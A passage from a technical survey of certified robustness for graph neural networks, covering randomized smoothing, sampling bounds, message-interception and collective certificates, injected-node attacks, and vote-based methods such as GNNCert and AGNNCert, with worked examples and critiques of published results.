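Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, proved that such a certificate is the best possible when all node pairs have the same flip probability. If the attacker makes more changes than the certificate allows, some base classifier consistent with $p_A$ and $p_B$ makes the smoothed prediction change or tie. The proof builds this classifier by assigning class A to the noisy graphs with the highest likelihood ratios, class B to those with the lowest, and the other classes to the rest. The theorem requires $p_A+p_B\le 1$, so that the sets assigned to A and B don't overlap, and the remaining probability must be small enough to divide among the other classes without giving any of them more than $p_B$.

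A network may still be far more robust than can be proved from its vote share. For example, suppose a target has 100 neighbours and the base network keeps its prediction as long as at least 53 edges remain. At $p=0.4$ the predicted class gets about 0.936 of the votes, the same as in the three-neighbour example, so the certified radius is again 2. But the smoothed classifier withstands 12 deletions, and the base network withstands 47. A certificate based only on the vote share can't give this network a larger radius, because a third deletion does change the prediction in the three-neighbour example.

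Wang and colleagues tested GCNs on Cora with a noise rate of 0.3. Their certified accuracy was 55% against 5 changed edges, 50% against 10 and 49% against 15. However, both the attacker and the noise could change only the target node's own edges, and such an attacker is much weaker than one who can change edges anywhere. With 2,707 possible neighbours, the noise added about 812 random edges to each target and removed about 30% of its real ones, which average four per node. The real edges can hardly have mattered much, which would also explain why certified accuracy falls so little between 10 and 15 changes. Wang and colleagues note that at a noise rate of 0.5 the edges carry no information, so the classifier depends only on features and no change to the edges can affect it.

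On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules in two classes, a smoothed network for classifying whole graphs reached a certified accuracy of 45% against 5 or 10 changed edges and 40% against 15. These results are weaker than they look, because a classifier that gave every molecule the more common label would be right at least half the time, and no attack could change its answer.

### From counts to a certificate

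So far we have treated $P$ as known, but the certifier can only estimate it from samples. In the three-neighbour example at $p=0.4$, the predicted class would typically appear 936 times in 1,000 samples. The true probability might be lower than this frequency, so the certificate has to use a lower bound that accounts for sampling error.

The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the value of $P$ at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability $\alpha$. If the true probability is lower, such a count is even less likely, so the bound is too high with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds for any number of samples and requires no normal approximation. For $k$ votes out of $N$, the bound is the $\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $N-k+1$.

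With $\alpha=0.001$, or 99.9% confidence, 936 votes out of 1,000 give a lower bound of about 0.91. This is below the 0.92 needed for two deletions, so the certifier can prove a radius of only 1. With 9,360 votes out of 10,000 for the same classifier, the bound rises to about 0.93 and the radius to 2. A run with 1,000 samples has roughly a one in ten chance of getting enough votes to certify two deletions, so certified radii can differ from run to run.

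If the lower bound is one half or less, the simple two-class test can't establish even which class the smoothed classifier predicts, so the certifier abstains. Suppose the leading class has a true probability of 0.52. With 1,000 samples, the bound would be about 0.47, and raising it above one half would take around 6,000.

The certifier also has to choose the class before it counts the votes for the bound, using a separate set of samples. With a single set, it would tend to pick a class whose vote count was high by chance. Bojchevski and colleagues used 1,000 samples to choose the class and another million to estimate its probability, with $\alpha=0.01$. When a certificate needed bounds for several classes at once, they divided $\alpha$ by the number of classes, as did Wang and colleagues.

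The number of samples limits the radius even if every vote is the same. With deletion noise at $p=0.4$ and 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote can certify a radius of at most 4 with 1,000 samples, 7 with 10,000 and 12 with a million. Certifying one more deletion takes about 2.5 times as many samples. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 samples by default. At their noise rate of 0.3 and with Cora's seven classes, 10,000 samples could certify at most 14 changes, so their result for 15 needed a larger sample, and they used 50,000. They found that raising the confidence level reduced certified accuracy only slightly.

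### Running time

Bojchevski and colleagues certified all the test nodes of Cora-ML against feature changes in under 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per node. Running the GCN on noisy graphs took nearly all of that time, at up to 1.5 milliseconds per graph. The average per node is low because each run classifies every node, so all the nodes share the same million noisy graphs. Certifying a single node this way would take almost as long as certifying them all, unless the certifier first extracted that node's neighbourhood from the graph.

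Nodes can share these samples because the noise covers the whole graph. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the noise affected only one target's links, so each of the 100 test nodes needed its own samples. But sampling is very easy to divide among many processors.

The network's design has little effect on randomized smoothing beyond the time each run takes. Depth, attention and unusual activation functions, which can make exact verification fail or loosen a relaxation, don't complicate the certificate calculation. Bojchevski and colleagues certified a GCN on PubMed, which has nearly 20,000 nodes, in the same way as on Cora-ML.

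### Is a probabilistic certificate a formal guarantee?

Ladner and colleagues argue that probabilistic guarantees are not enough, at least for uses such as power grids, and several newer papers present their defences' lack of randomness as an advantage. Li and Wang (2025) promise "deterministic certification" in *AGNNCert*, and *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) claims a similar guarantee for attacks on the training data.

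One good reason for caution is that errors can add up across nodes, since $\alpha$ applies to each node separately. Cora-ML has about 2,500 test nodes in these experiments, so at $\alpha=0.01$ the guarantee permits an average of up to 25 false certificates. The errors may also come in clusters because all nodes share the same noisy graphs. A certifier can make the guarantee hold for all nodes together by dividing $\alpha$ by the number of nodes, but it then needs nearly four times as many samples to keep the bounds as tight.

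A second problem is that the ideal smoothed classifier would require infinitely many samples, so a real system votes over a limited number. In the three-neighbour example at $p=0.4$, two deletions leave the predicted class with a probability of 0.6, so the certificate is correct. But a system that voted over 100 noisy graphs would fail to return a clear majority for that class about 3% of the time. An attacker who could predict the random draws might choose the deletions to exploit this. More samples at prediction time make such failures rare, but a certificate with $\alpha=0.001$ doesn't mean that the system fails at most once in a thousand predictions.

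Randomized smoothing is still as mathematically rigorous as any deterministic method. Chance enters only through the certifier's own random draws. The theorem covers every possible attack within the budget and makes no assumption about how likely an attack is or how clever the attacker is. Lowering $\alpha$ to raise confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% takes only about 2.4 times as many samples for bounds of the same width. The numerical errors of exact verifiers have no stated limit comparable to $\alpha$.

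The certificate therefore seems to be a formal guarantee about the ideal smoothed classifier, with a known chance of error. For a power grid, the vote that the system takes when it makes a prediction is the weaker part, and a safety case would have to cover it separately.

### The comparison with dual and PageRank certificates

Bojchevski and colleagues compared smoothing with two earlier methods, the dual certificate for changed features and the PageRank certificate for changed edges. Smoothing has no local budget, so they set the local budgets of the other methods equal to the global budget.

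For feature perturbations, tested with GCNs on Cora-ML, smoothing certified slightly more nodes than the dual method against deletions and fewer against additions. But the dual implementation did not distinguish between the two, so a budget of ten flips covered ten deletions, ten additions and every mixture. The smoothing results for deletions and additions also used different noise rates, and therefore two different smoothed classifiers. Because the dual method covered more attacks with a single network and no sampling, smoothing's slight lead on deletions is a weak argument for using it.

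The result for edges favours smoothing more clearly. Bojchevski and colleagues certified 50 random test nodes with the slow, relaxed PageRank bound for global budgets. They considered only deletions, because the PageRank method took more than 12 hours on additions. Smoothing certified significantly more nodes, and its lead grew with the budget, even though it faced a stronger attacker. In the PageRank test, the attacker could not delete the edges of a spanning tree. Each deletion in the smoothing certificate also removed an undirected edge, which counts as two directed edges in the PageRank method.

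Even so, the two curves describe different classifiers. The PageRank certificate applies to the PPNP network itself, and the smoothing certificate applies to a vote over noisy graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a fair comparison, since the original networks tend to be less robust than their smoothed versions. Smoothing may have certified more nodes because its bound was tighter, its classifier was more robust, or both. With a global budget, the PageRank bound is also a relaxation and may have been loose at large budgets. The result is therefore more useful for choosing a new system than for judging an existing PPNP network.

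### Accuracy under noise

The base classifier has to classify nodes in randomly changed graphs, so Bojchevski and colleagues trained it on noisy graphs, with one new random version at each step. This consistently led to more certified nodes than ordinary training. Averaging over up to 100 noisy versions per step did not help further. With noise in the features, the smoothed GCN was more accurate than the ordinary one. The researchers compare this effect to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the input or network. Noise in the edges was more harmful, and accuracy fell as the noise rates rose.

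The loss of accuracy is worst when certifying against edge additions, which attackers usually prefer, because certifying many additions takes a high $p_+$. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy drops below 50% at $p_+=0.1$. It keeps the strong noise and tries to recover the lost accuracy in two steps.

The first step cleans up each noisy graph before it reaches the base classifier. A separate model predicts from the node features which edges are plausible, then removes unlikely edges and adds likely ones. One version uses the words that two papers share, and two others learn which features tend to go with an edge. Because the predictions depend only on the features, the system can calculate them once and reuse them for every noisy graph. The certificate remains valid because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including a GNN with a cleaning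 step in front of it.

The second step discards votes in which the network has low confidence. This is less obviously safe, because an attack may change which votes are discarded. It can work because "discarded" can be treated as an extra class that can never win, with $p_A$ and $p_B$ compared as shares of all the votes, including the discarded ones. The filter then increases the lead only if it removes more votes from the rival than from the predicted class. For example, under deletion noise at $p=0.4$, certifying one deletion requires a lead of more than 0.6. If the predicted class has 78% of the votes and its rival 22%, the lead is 0.56 and the certificate fails. If the filter removes 4 points from the predicted class and 14 from the rival, the lead becomes $0.74-0.08=0.66$ and the certificate succeeds.

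Lai and colleagues report that cleaning the graphs raised accuracy on Citeseer from 14.7% to 70.9%. With both steps, certified accuracy against 20 added edges rose from 14.7% to 72.6%. On Cora-ML, they report increases over plain smoothing of 437% in accuracy on the clean graph and 409% in certified accuracy against 20 added edges. The running time was comparable to plain smoothing.

These gains are large in large part because plain smoothing started so low. Citeseer has six classes, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, and plain smoothing did worse than that. Its accuracy was also the same with and without the attacker, as one would expect of a classifier that gives almost every node the same label. A certified accuracy of 72.6% is impressive in absolute terms, but the natural comparison is with the baseline that Gosch and colleagues recommend, a network that uses only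 the node features. AuditVotes rebuilds the graph from those same features, which this attacker can't change, so some of its robustness may come from relying less on the edges. Lai and colleagues did make their test harder in one important way by keeping the test nodes out of the training graph, so the model could not score well by memorizing the clean graph.

Better features might make this kind of cleaning more effective. In *LLM-enhanced* GNNs, a large language model turns the text attached to each node into its features. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested 24 combinations of feature model and GNN against nine attacks on the training data. These networks lost a smaller share of their accuracy than a baseline with simpler text features, and a defence that used the new features to clean the graph helped substantially.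 Because these results cover only particular attacks, they don't prove a lower bound on robustness. Smoothing could use such a network as its base classifier without any change to the theorem, but would have to run it thousands of times. If the attacker changes only edges, the language model needs to process each text only once, and the much smaller GNN is the only part that runs on every noisy graph.

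Cleaning and filtering improve the votes, but the certificate still uses only the vote counts. Two nodes with the same counts get the same radius, even if one has three neighbours and the other a hundred. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* calls such certificates overly pessimistic for this reason, and tightens them by accounting for how messages travel through the graph.

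## Smoothing that uses the graph's structure

Suppose a GNN has two layers and an attacker controls a node two steps from the target. That node can influence the prediction only through a neighbour it shares with the target. If the noise deletes either edge on that path, the attacker cannot affect that vote. A certificate based only on vote counts can't use this fact, because it has to allow for a base classifier whose output depends on the distant node even when no path connects it to the target, which is impossible for a message-passing network.

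### Intercepting messages

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* builds a certificate on this observation. It assumes an attacker who controls up to $\rho$ nodes and can give them any features, but cannot change edges. The noise deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and masks each node with probability $p_a$. Masking replaces all of a node's features with one fixed vector, which the network learns during training.

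If the noise stops every message from the attacked nodes, the base network sees the same information about the target as it did before the attack, so its vote stays the same. Only the other votes can change. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one message from an attacked node arrives. The attack can lower the predicted class's share $p_A$ by at most $\Delta$ and raise the strongest rival's share $p_B$ by at most $\Delta$. The prediction is therefore robust if

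$$p_A - \Delta > p_B + \Delta,$$

which means that the lead must be greater than $2\Delta$.

For a single attacked node two steps away, connected to the target by one path, a message arrives if both edges survive and the node keeps its features:

$$\Delta = (1-p_d)^2(1-p_a).$$

With two separate paths, at least one of them must survive:

$$\Delta = \Big[1-\big(1-(1-p_d)^2\big)^2\Big](1-p_a).$$

The factor $1-p_a$ appears only once because both paths start at the same node. With $p_d=0.3$ and $p_a=0.8$, the results are:

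| Attacked node | Chance that a message arrives | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| A neighbour, one edge | 0.140 | 0.280 |
| Two steps away, one path | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| Two steps away, two paths | 0.148 | 0.296 |

A certificate that ignored the edges would need a lead of 0.4 in every row. More distant nodes are usually less dangerous, but here a node two steps away, connected by two paths, is slightly more dangerous than a neighbour connected by a single edge.

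The certifier doesn't know which nodes the attacker controls, so it assumes the worst ones. It calculates $\Delta_i$ for every node that can reach the target, takes the $\rho$ largest values, and combines them as if the messages were independent:

$$\Delta \le 1-\prod_{i=1}^{\rho}(1-\Delta_i).$$

Assuming that paths fail independently is safe because paths that share an edge tend to fail together, which makes the noise more likely to stop all of them. An exact calculation may need twice as many terms for each additional path. It would also gain little in practice, since the worst attacker picks nodes on separate branches, where the independence assumption is correct.

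The three-neighbour example shows how much stronger this attacker is. Let $q$ be the probability that the noise stops a given neighbour's message, and let masking set the neighbour's feature to 0. The predicted class starts with a share of $1-q^3$, and one attacked neighbour gives $\Delta = 1-q$, so the class is guaranteed to keep only $q-q^3$. This is never more than 0.385, so no noise rates can certify even one attacked neighbour. The bound is tight here, because an attacker who sets the neighbour's feature to −100 flips every vote in which its message arrives, leaving the class with exactly $q-q^3$. Ordinary smoothing certified two deletions on the same network, but that attacker could only delete neighbours, not send false messages.

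### Faster, but with a ceiling

A certificate that counts changed features is of little use against an attacker who controls whole nodes. Even at its best, black-box smoothing certified fewer than 19 deleted words on average in Cora-ML, where each paper has thousands of features. The interception certificate does not depend on the number of features, but it treats a node with one changed word as fully compromised, so it wastes information when the attacker makes only small changes. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) combines the two approaches by adding noise only to the features of randomly chosen nodes. It improves the trade-off between accuracy and robustness most clearly when the attacker controls few nodes but changes their features a lot.

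On Cora-ML, the interception certificates stopped improving after about 2,000 samples, which took 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds to find the paths. Black-box smoothing used a million samples and took up to 25 minutes. Most of the time saved comes from using fewer samples. One reason so few are enough is a limitation of the certificate. It needs $\Delta$ to be below one half even if the vote is unanimous, so every prediction has a maximum radius that more samples cannot raise. With masking alone, $\Delta = 1-p_a^\rho$, so a masking rate of 0.85 allows a radius of at most 4, and a radius of 10 requires a rate above 0.933. Black-box certificates for deletion noise have no such maximum, since their radius keeps growing as the vote approaches unanimity.

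Deleting edges as well as masking nodes makes it possible to certify robustness against more attacked nodes when they are distant from the target. At the rates in the table, masking alone could certify robustness against at most three attacked nodes, while the combination could do so for up to six nodes that are each two steps from the target and connected to it by one path. In tests of such attacks, the combination gave the best trade-off between certified robustness and accuracy on Cora-ML and Citeseer, but deleting edges alone was better on PubMed.

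The certificate also requires a known graph, because it is computed by counting paths, and an attacker who can add edges can create as many new paths as the budget allows. If the attacker cannot change the edges, removing some of them beforehand strengthens the certificate. A preprocessing step that cut the number of directed edges in Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606 left accuracy at 80% and significantly increased robustness to attacks from two steps away. This assumes that the attacker changes features only after the preprocessing and cannot influence which edges it removes.

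Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than running time on large graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, the smoothed network classified only 53% of the tested nodes correctly. Adding a connection that passes the target node's own features through unmasked can recover accuracy, but then the certificate no longer covers attacks on those features.

Small neighbourhoods can be certified without sampling error. A deterministic version of smoothing keeps a fixed number of the surrounding nodes, deletes the rest, and averages the network's output over every possible choice of nodes to keep. Many choices leave the same nodes connected to the target, so the certifier runs the network once for each distinct connected group instead of once for each choice. Gosch and colleagues also avoid sampling, but they use a fixed set of voters.

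### One attacker, one budget

Nearly all the certified ratios so far count nodes that are robust when each is certified separately, which allows the attacker to perturb the graph differently for every node. A real attacker who wants to change many predictions has to do it with one perturbed graph and one budget.

In a graph made of 100 separate copies of the three-neighbour example, each prediction has a certified radius of 2. An attacker with a budget of 30 deletions can change any one prediction, so certifying each prediction separately proves none of them robust. But changing each prediction takes three deletions, so the attacker can change at most ten, and at least 90 stay the same.

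*Collective Robustness Certificates* turns this reasoning into a mixed-integer program. Let $r_n$ be the radius that an ordinary certificate gives node $n$, and let $R(n)$ be the nodes that can influence its prediction. The attacker makes $b_m$ changes at node $m$, and $t_n$ is 1 if the prediction at node $n$ may be lost. For one type of feature change and a global budget $B$, the program is

$$\max \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m\in R(n)} b_m \ge (r_n+1)\,t_n, \qquad \sum_m b_m \le B.$$

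The $b_m$ are whole numbers and each $t_n$ is 0 or 1. The number of nodes minus the maximum is the number of predictions guaranteed to survive the same attack. To save time, the certifier relaxes this problem to a linear program, which allows fractional values, so the attacker can partly break a prediction.

On Citeseer, with a smoothed GCN and an attacker who deletes words, the average certified radius rose from 7.18 to 351.73. Each certificate took 0.29 seconds once the separate certificates had been computed. The method also works with the dual certificate. When the attacker instead adds words, at most 21 per node, the average radius rose from 17.12 to 971.36, and each certificate took 0.39 seconds.

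These averages are taken over budgets, weighted by the share of predictions certified at each budget, so an average of 352 does not mean that a typical node withstands 352 deletions. In Citeseer, 352 deletions amount to only one for every six nodes. The collective certificate leaves the radius of each single node unchanged, so it adds no protection against a fraudster who cares about only one account and can spend the whole budget on it. It is useful to the operator of the whole system, who wants to know how many predictions one attack could damage.

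The program can also include constraints that the original certificate lacks, such as a limit on the changes at each node or on the number of nodes the attacker controls. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 1,000 deleted edges, limiting the attacker to one deletion per node more than doubled the certified ratio.

Running time depends strongly on the graph and the attack. Each certificate took 336 seconds on PubMed, over a thousand times as long as on Citeseer, although PubMed has only about nine times as many nodes. Letting the attacker delete both words and edges raised the time on Cora-ML from 2 to 107 seconds. In that test, at a certified ratio of 50%, the separate certificates covered at most 6 deleted words, compared with 39 for the collective certificate.

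The gain disappears if the attacker can add edges, because any node can then become a neighbour of any other. $R(n)$ then has to include the whole graph, and every change counts against every prediction. Even with fixed edges, the method has no advantage if the same few nodes influence all the predictions. It counts changes without checking whether one set of changes could flip two predictions at once. Without the fractional relaxation, however, the result is the best possible for smoothed classifiers, given only their vote shares and which nodes can influence each prediction.

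Any improvement in the separate certificates carries over to the collective certificate. AuditVotes, the vote-cleaning system of Lai and colleagues, added less than 1% to the running time of smoothing on Citeseer, but it also adds edges between similar nodes, which could be far apart in the original graph. Each prediction might then depend on many more nodes, which would reduce the benefit of the shared budget.

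Attackers who corrupt training data also face a shared budget. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* includes a collective program in which the attacker must choose one set of false labels for all test nodes. Outside graphs, *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) applies one budget of poisoned examples to a set of test inputs, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a similar certificate for groups of predictions by voting classifiers.

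### When every node matters a little

In networks based on PageRank, every node can influence every prediction, but most of the influence comes from nearby nodes. The collective program cannot use this because it treats a node as either relevant or irrelevant. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) accounts for degrees of relevance by using different noise for different predictions. To classify nodes in one part of the graph, the method adds little noise there and more to distant parts. The nearby information keeps the prediction accurate, and the stronger noise elsewhere makes distant changes less harmful.

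Each prediction then has its own price list. It is robust as long as

$$\sum_m w_m^{(n)} b_m < \eta^{(n)},$$

where $\eta^{(n)}$ measures its overall robustness and the weight $w_m^{(n)}$ is small where the noise is strong. Suppose that a graph has two clusters, and a prediction in either one has $\eta=3$, a weight of 1 for changes in its own cluster and 0.1 for changes in the other. Three changes are enough to threaten either cluster. Threatening both takes six, so an attacker with a budget of five has to choose. A linear program again finds the attacker's best choice. Setting the weights outside $R(n)$ to zero gives the earlier collective certificate as a special case.

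Schuchardt and colleagues tested localized smoothing on Citeseer with APPNP, the fast approximation of PPNP, dividing the graph into five clusters. It gave higher accuracy and larger certified radii than uniform noise and separate certificates, especially for deleted words. In some cases accuracy rose by more than 7 percentage points.

Using different noise levels has two drawbacks. The exact likelihood-ratio calculation takes time exponential in the number of different noise rates, so the method uses a faster certificate based on the mean and variance of the network's class scores. It also has to divide its samples among the clusters. On Citeseer, each cluster got 100,000 of the 500,000 samples, and localized smoothing still did better. It lost most of its advantage in an image pixel-labelling test with 15 regions once uniform smoothing could use the same total number of samples. The user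 also has to guess in advance which parts of the input matter to which predictions. This is easier in a citation graph, where neighbours tend to share a class, than in many other settings.

### Injected nodes

An attacker who creates fake accounts adds both nodes and edges, which defeats the earlier collective certificate. Masking doesn't help either, because a new node can still affect the network when its features are hidden. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) therefore randomly deletes whole nodes as well as edges. It gave far higher certified accuracy against injected nodes than an adapted version of ordinary graph smoothing, but it certified each prediction separately.

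Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, added the shared budget. Their attacker injects up to $\rho$ nodes with arbitrary features and at most $\tau$ edges each. The certificate uses the same bound on arriving messages as before, but the new edges are variables that the attacker chooses. A path through two injected nodes contains two such edges, so the optimization problem includes products of variables and is NP-hard. They relax it to a linear program, which they shrink by tracking only how many links each injected node has to other injected nodes, rather than the individual links.

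The experiment tested 100 randomly chosen Citeseer nodes that the smoothed network had classified correctly, and each injected node had four edges. The noise deleted edges at a rate of 0.9 and nodes at a rate of 0.8.

| Injected nodes | Certified separately | Certified collectively |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 81.2% |

A short calculation explains most of the table. A message from an injected node crosses a direct edge with probability $0.1\times0.2=0.02$, so 35 such edges bring $\Delta$ above one half, which defeats even a unanimous vote. An attacker with 50 nodes can connect all of them to any one target, so certifying each target separately cannot succeed. But 140 nodes have only 560 edges in total, enough to do this to 16 targets. Indirect paths and less than unanimous votes can account for the few other targets that the method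 fails to certify.

The collective method does slightly worse with 20 injected nodes because its linear program can count a prediction as partly lost when the attacker cannot break it. Lai and colleagues suggest using both certificates, which share the same votes and so require no extra samples. Solving the linear program for 140 injected nodes took about a minute.

A bigger drawback may be that the network can learn less from the graph. At these noise rates, a genuine neighbour's message also gets through only 2% of the time. Lai and colleagues excluded settings in which the smoothed network was less accurate than one that uses only node features, but that is a weak test, because injected nodes cannot affect a features-only network. With 140 injected nodes, the smoothed network would have to be about 23% more accurate in relative terms than the features-only network, for example 74% against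 60%, to match its certified accuracy.

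## Majority votes over parts of the graph

Voting methods split the graph or the training data into groups and make one prediction, or vote, from each group. With only a few dozen voters, a certifier can count every vote, which avoids the sampling error in smoothing, where vote shares are estimated from samples. Voting methods work with any base classifier because the proof depends only on the vote counts and a limit on how many votes one change can alter.

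### From a vote count to a radius

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) limits how many votes an edge change can affect by using a fixed hash function to divide the edges into groups. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The method hashes the identifiers of an edge's two endpoints, and the result determines the edge's group. Each voter receives all the nodes but only one group of edges. An edge's group doesn't depend on any other edge, so adding or deleting one edge changes only one voter's input. If the method instead assigned edges to the groups in turn, deleting the first edge would shift all the rest and could change every vote.

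The hash must use only information that the attacker can't change. Node identifiers are safe if inserting a new node doesn't change the existing identifiers. Gosch and colleagues hash the endpoints' features instead, which is safe because the attacker they consider can't change features.

Let $N_c$ be the number of votes for class $c$, let $l$ be the winning class, and let ties go to the class with the lower number. If an attack alters at most $M$ votes, the winner keeps at least $N_l - M$ and a rival gets at most $N_c + M$. The winner therefore still wins if, for every rival,

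$$N_l - M \;\ge\; N_c + M + \mathbf{1}[c<l],$$

where the last term is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Solving for $M$ gives the number of altered votes that the prediction can withstand:

$$M \;\le\; \left\lfloor \frac{N_l - \max_{c\ne l}\big(N_c + \mathbf{1}[c<l]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

With a vote of 16 to 14, for example, one altered vote produces a tie, so the radius is 1 if the winning class has the lower class number and 0 otherwise. The radius cannot exceed half the number of groups.

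In the three-neighbour example with one edge per group, every voter has one neighbour and votes for the predicted class, so the vote is 3 to 0. The formula gives a radius of 1 whichever class wins ties. Deleting one edge leaves a voter with no neighbours and changes the vote to 2 to 1, and deleting a second changes it to 1 to 2, so the certificate is exact here. But the voting classifier needs two surviving edges, which makes it less robust than the original network, which needs only one and so withstands two deletions.

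A real hash might not give each edge its own group. If it assigned the three edges to three groups at random, it would separate them in only two out of nine cases. In six of the nine, two edges would share a group and leave one group empty. The empty group would vote for the rival, and the 2-to-1 vote would have a radius of 0. In the remaining case, all three edges would share a group and the ensemble would get the prediction wrong.

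As printed, the term for ties in the main theorem of *GNNCert* can make the radius one too large. For a 3 to 0 vote, the theorem gives a radius of 2 if the winning class has the lower number. The proof in the appendix uses a strict inequality and gives the correct radius, 1. Xia and colleagues also prove that no better bound is possible without information about the base classifier, so the bound is tight in the same sense as in smoothing.

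### GNNCert against smoothing

GNNCert classifies whole graphs and by default splits their edges into 30 groups. The base classifier has to classify a graph from about a thirtieth of its edges, so Xia and colleagues train it on subgraphs made the same way. The ensemble's accuracy was at most 3% below that of an ordinary network on six of their eight datasets, but as much as 15% below on the other two, REDDIT-B and NCI1.

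They compared GNNCert with three smoothing methods, each using 1,000 noisy graphs and 99.9% confidence. Two were the methods of Bojchevski and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, and the third keeps a random 10% of the edges. GNNCert had the highest certified accuracy in most cases. On the molecule dataset MUTAG it reached 92% against one changed edge. It was also much faster at test time:

| Dataset | GNNCert | Smoothing, fastest | Smoothing, slowest |
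|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 8 s | 25 s | 48 s |
| PROTEINS | 13 s | 196 s | 788 s |
| ENZYMES | 11 s | 95 s | 2,629 s |
| NCI1 | 22 s | 525 s | 4,488 s |

GNNCert is faster mainly because it runs the network on 30 graphs instead of 1,000. When the smoothing methods also used 30 noisy graphs on MUTAG, they took 8 to 13 seconds, but their certified accuracy fell very quickly as the budget grew, because 30 random samples give a poor estimate of the true vote shares. GNNCert has only 30 votes in total and counts them all, so it doesn't need to estimate the shares.

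The comparison of certified accuracy is less fair to smoothing. Bojchevski and colleagues' method was designed to use different rates for adding and deleting edges, but Xia and colleagues set both rates to 0.3. On PROTEINS, whose graphs average 39 nodes and 73 edges, this adds about 200 random edges to a typical graph. Equal rates also make the noise the same as in Wang and colleagues' method, so the two base classifiers should be about equally accurate. On MUTAG they scored 68% and 89%, which suggests that something else differed. At these settings, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 samples can certify at most 9 changes, while 30 groups allow up to 15. The results are good evidence of GNNCert's speed, but they don't show that voting is more robust than well-tuned smoothing.

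GNNCert can also cover changed features by dividing the nodes into groups and giving each voter the features of only one group. An attacker who rewrites all the features of one node then alters one vote. To cover changes to both edges and features, GNNCert needs a subgraph for every combination of an edge group and a feature group, which makes 900 subgraphs with 30 groups of each kind. One changed edge then affects 30 votes, so the largest possible radius is still 15 despite the extra computation.

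### Edges, nodes and features together

Li and Wang's AGNNCert avoids the 900 subgraphs. Each voter again sees one group of edges, but with all the features. In a message-passing network, a node without edges can't influence any other node. So if an attacker rewrites the features of a node with three edges, at most three voters have an edge that could carry the false information. Inserting or deleting a node with three edges also alters at most three votes. For whole graphs, the pooling step must leave out the isolated nodes, or their features would reach every vote.

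Counting edges makes this certificate weak against well-connected nodes, since a fake account with 100 followers could use up a budget of 100 edges. A second version of AGNNCert assigns nodes, rather than edges, to groups. It splits every undirected edge into two directed ones and puts each node's outgoing edges in that node's group. Each node can then send messages in only one subgraph, so a fake account alters at most one vote about any other node, however many followers it has. If $u$ and $v$ belong to different groups, changing the edge between them affects two subgraphs. In each subgraph, though, the change affects only the receiving node, which can't pass the message on, so it still alters at most one vote about any single target.

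In tests with combined changes, AGNNCert correctly classified and certified about 70% of nodes at a budget of 200 and about 60% of graphs at a budget of 10. For the version that assigns nodes to groups, the budget is the number of changed edges and nodes, while for the other version it is the number of affected edges. On PROTEINS, both versions tolerated up to 15 changes to edges and features, compared with 7 for GNNCert. Accuracy without an attack was mostly within 5 percentage points of an ordinary network's.

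Li and Wang also compared AGNNCert with Node-aware Bi-smoothing against injected nodes with five edges each. The edge version certified about as many nodes as smoothing, and the node version certified many more. On PubMed, testing took about 43 seconds with the node version and nearly 17 hours with smoothing, which used 50,000 samples. AGNNCert also ran on Amazon2M, a graph of 2.4 million products linked by 62 million joint purchases. Testing took 107 seconds with 80 groups and 1.1 seconds with the undefended network. Accuracy fell from 72% to 68% with the defense.

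For node classification, the certificate can cover only changes to edges and to other nodes, a limit missing from the theorems. The target's own features appear in every subgraph, so an attacker who changes them can alter every vote. A network that uses only the target's own features is unaffected by changes to edges and other nodes, so it is again the baseline to beat.

For a typical node, AGNNCert is close to the features-only baseline. Certifying 200 changes takes at least 400 groups, and the average node in Cora-ML has 5.6 neighbours, so at least 394 of the 400 votes on a typical target use only its own features. Before any attack, AGNNCert with a GCN reached at best 70% accuracy on Cora-ML and 67% on Citeseer. The features-only network reached 74% and 70% in tests by Gosch and colleagues, which used different splits of the data. For these two graphs, there is no evidence that AGNNCert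 offers any advantage over ignoring the edges. The method is better suited to classifying whole graphs, where a features-only network would still be vulnerable to injected nodes.

### When the attacker changes the training data

All of AGNNCert's voters share one trained network. If an attacker corrupts its training data, every vote may change, so the vote count no longer guarantees robustness. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* solves this by training a separate network for each group. Its method, PGNNCert, divides the training graphs in the same two ways as AGNNCert. An edge added to the training data can change only the networks whose groups contain it, and the others keep exactly the same weights. Training must be repeatable, including the random starting weights, because otherwise two runs on identical data could give different votes.

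The radius again follows from the vote gap, but in node classification one changed edge can now affect two votes. Changing an edge between $u$ and $v$ alters what $u$ receives in one group and what $v$ receives in another. For a trained network and a single target node, only one of these changes matters. During training, both nodes may influence the weights, so two of the networks may change.

PGNNCert certified some node classifications against 25 changes with 50 groups, and some graph classifications against 30 changes with 60 groups. These are the most changes that any vote of the same size allows. The table compares its certified accuracy on graph classification with that of bagging, which trains each voter on a random sample of the training data.

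| Dataset | Method | No changes | 5 edges | 10 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Bagging | 76% | 21% | 0% |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, edges grouped | 74% | 52% | 26% |
| PROTEINS | PGNNCert, nodes grouped | 78% | 47% | 10% |
| DD | Bagging | 79% | 31% | 0% |
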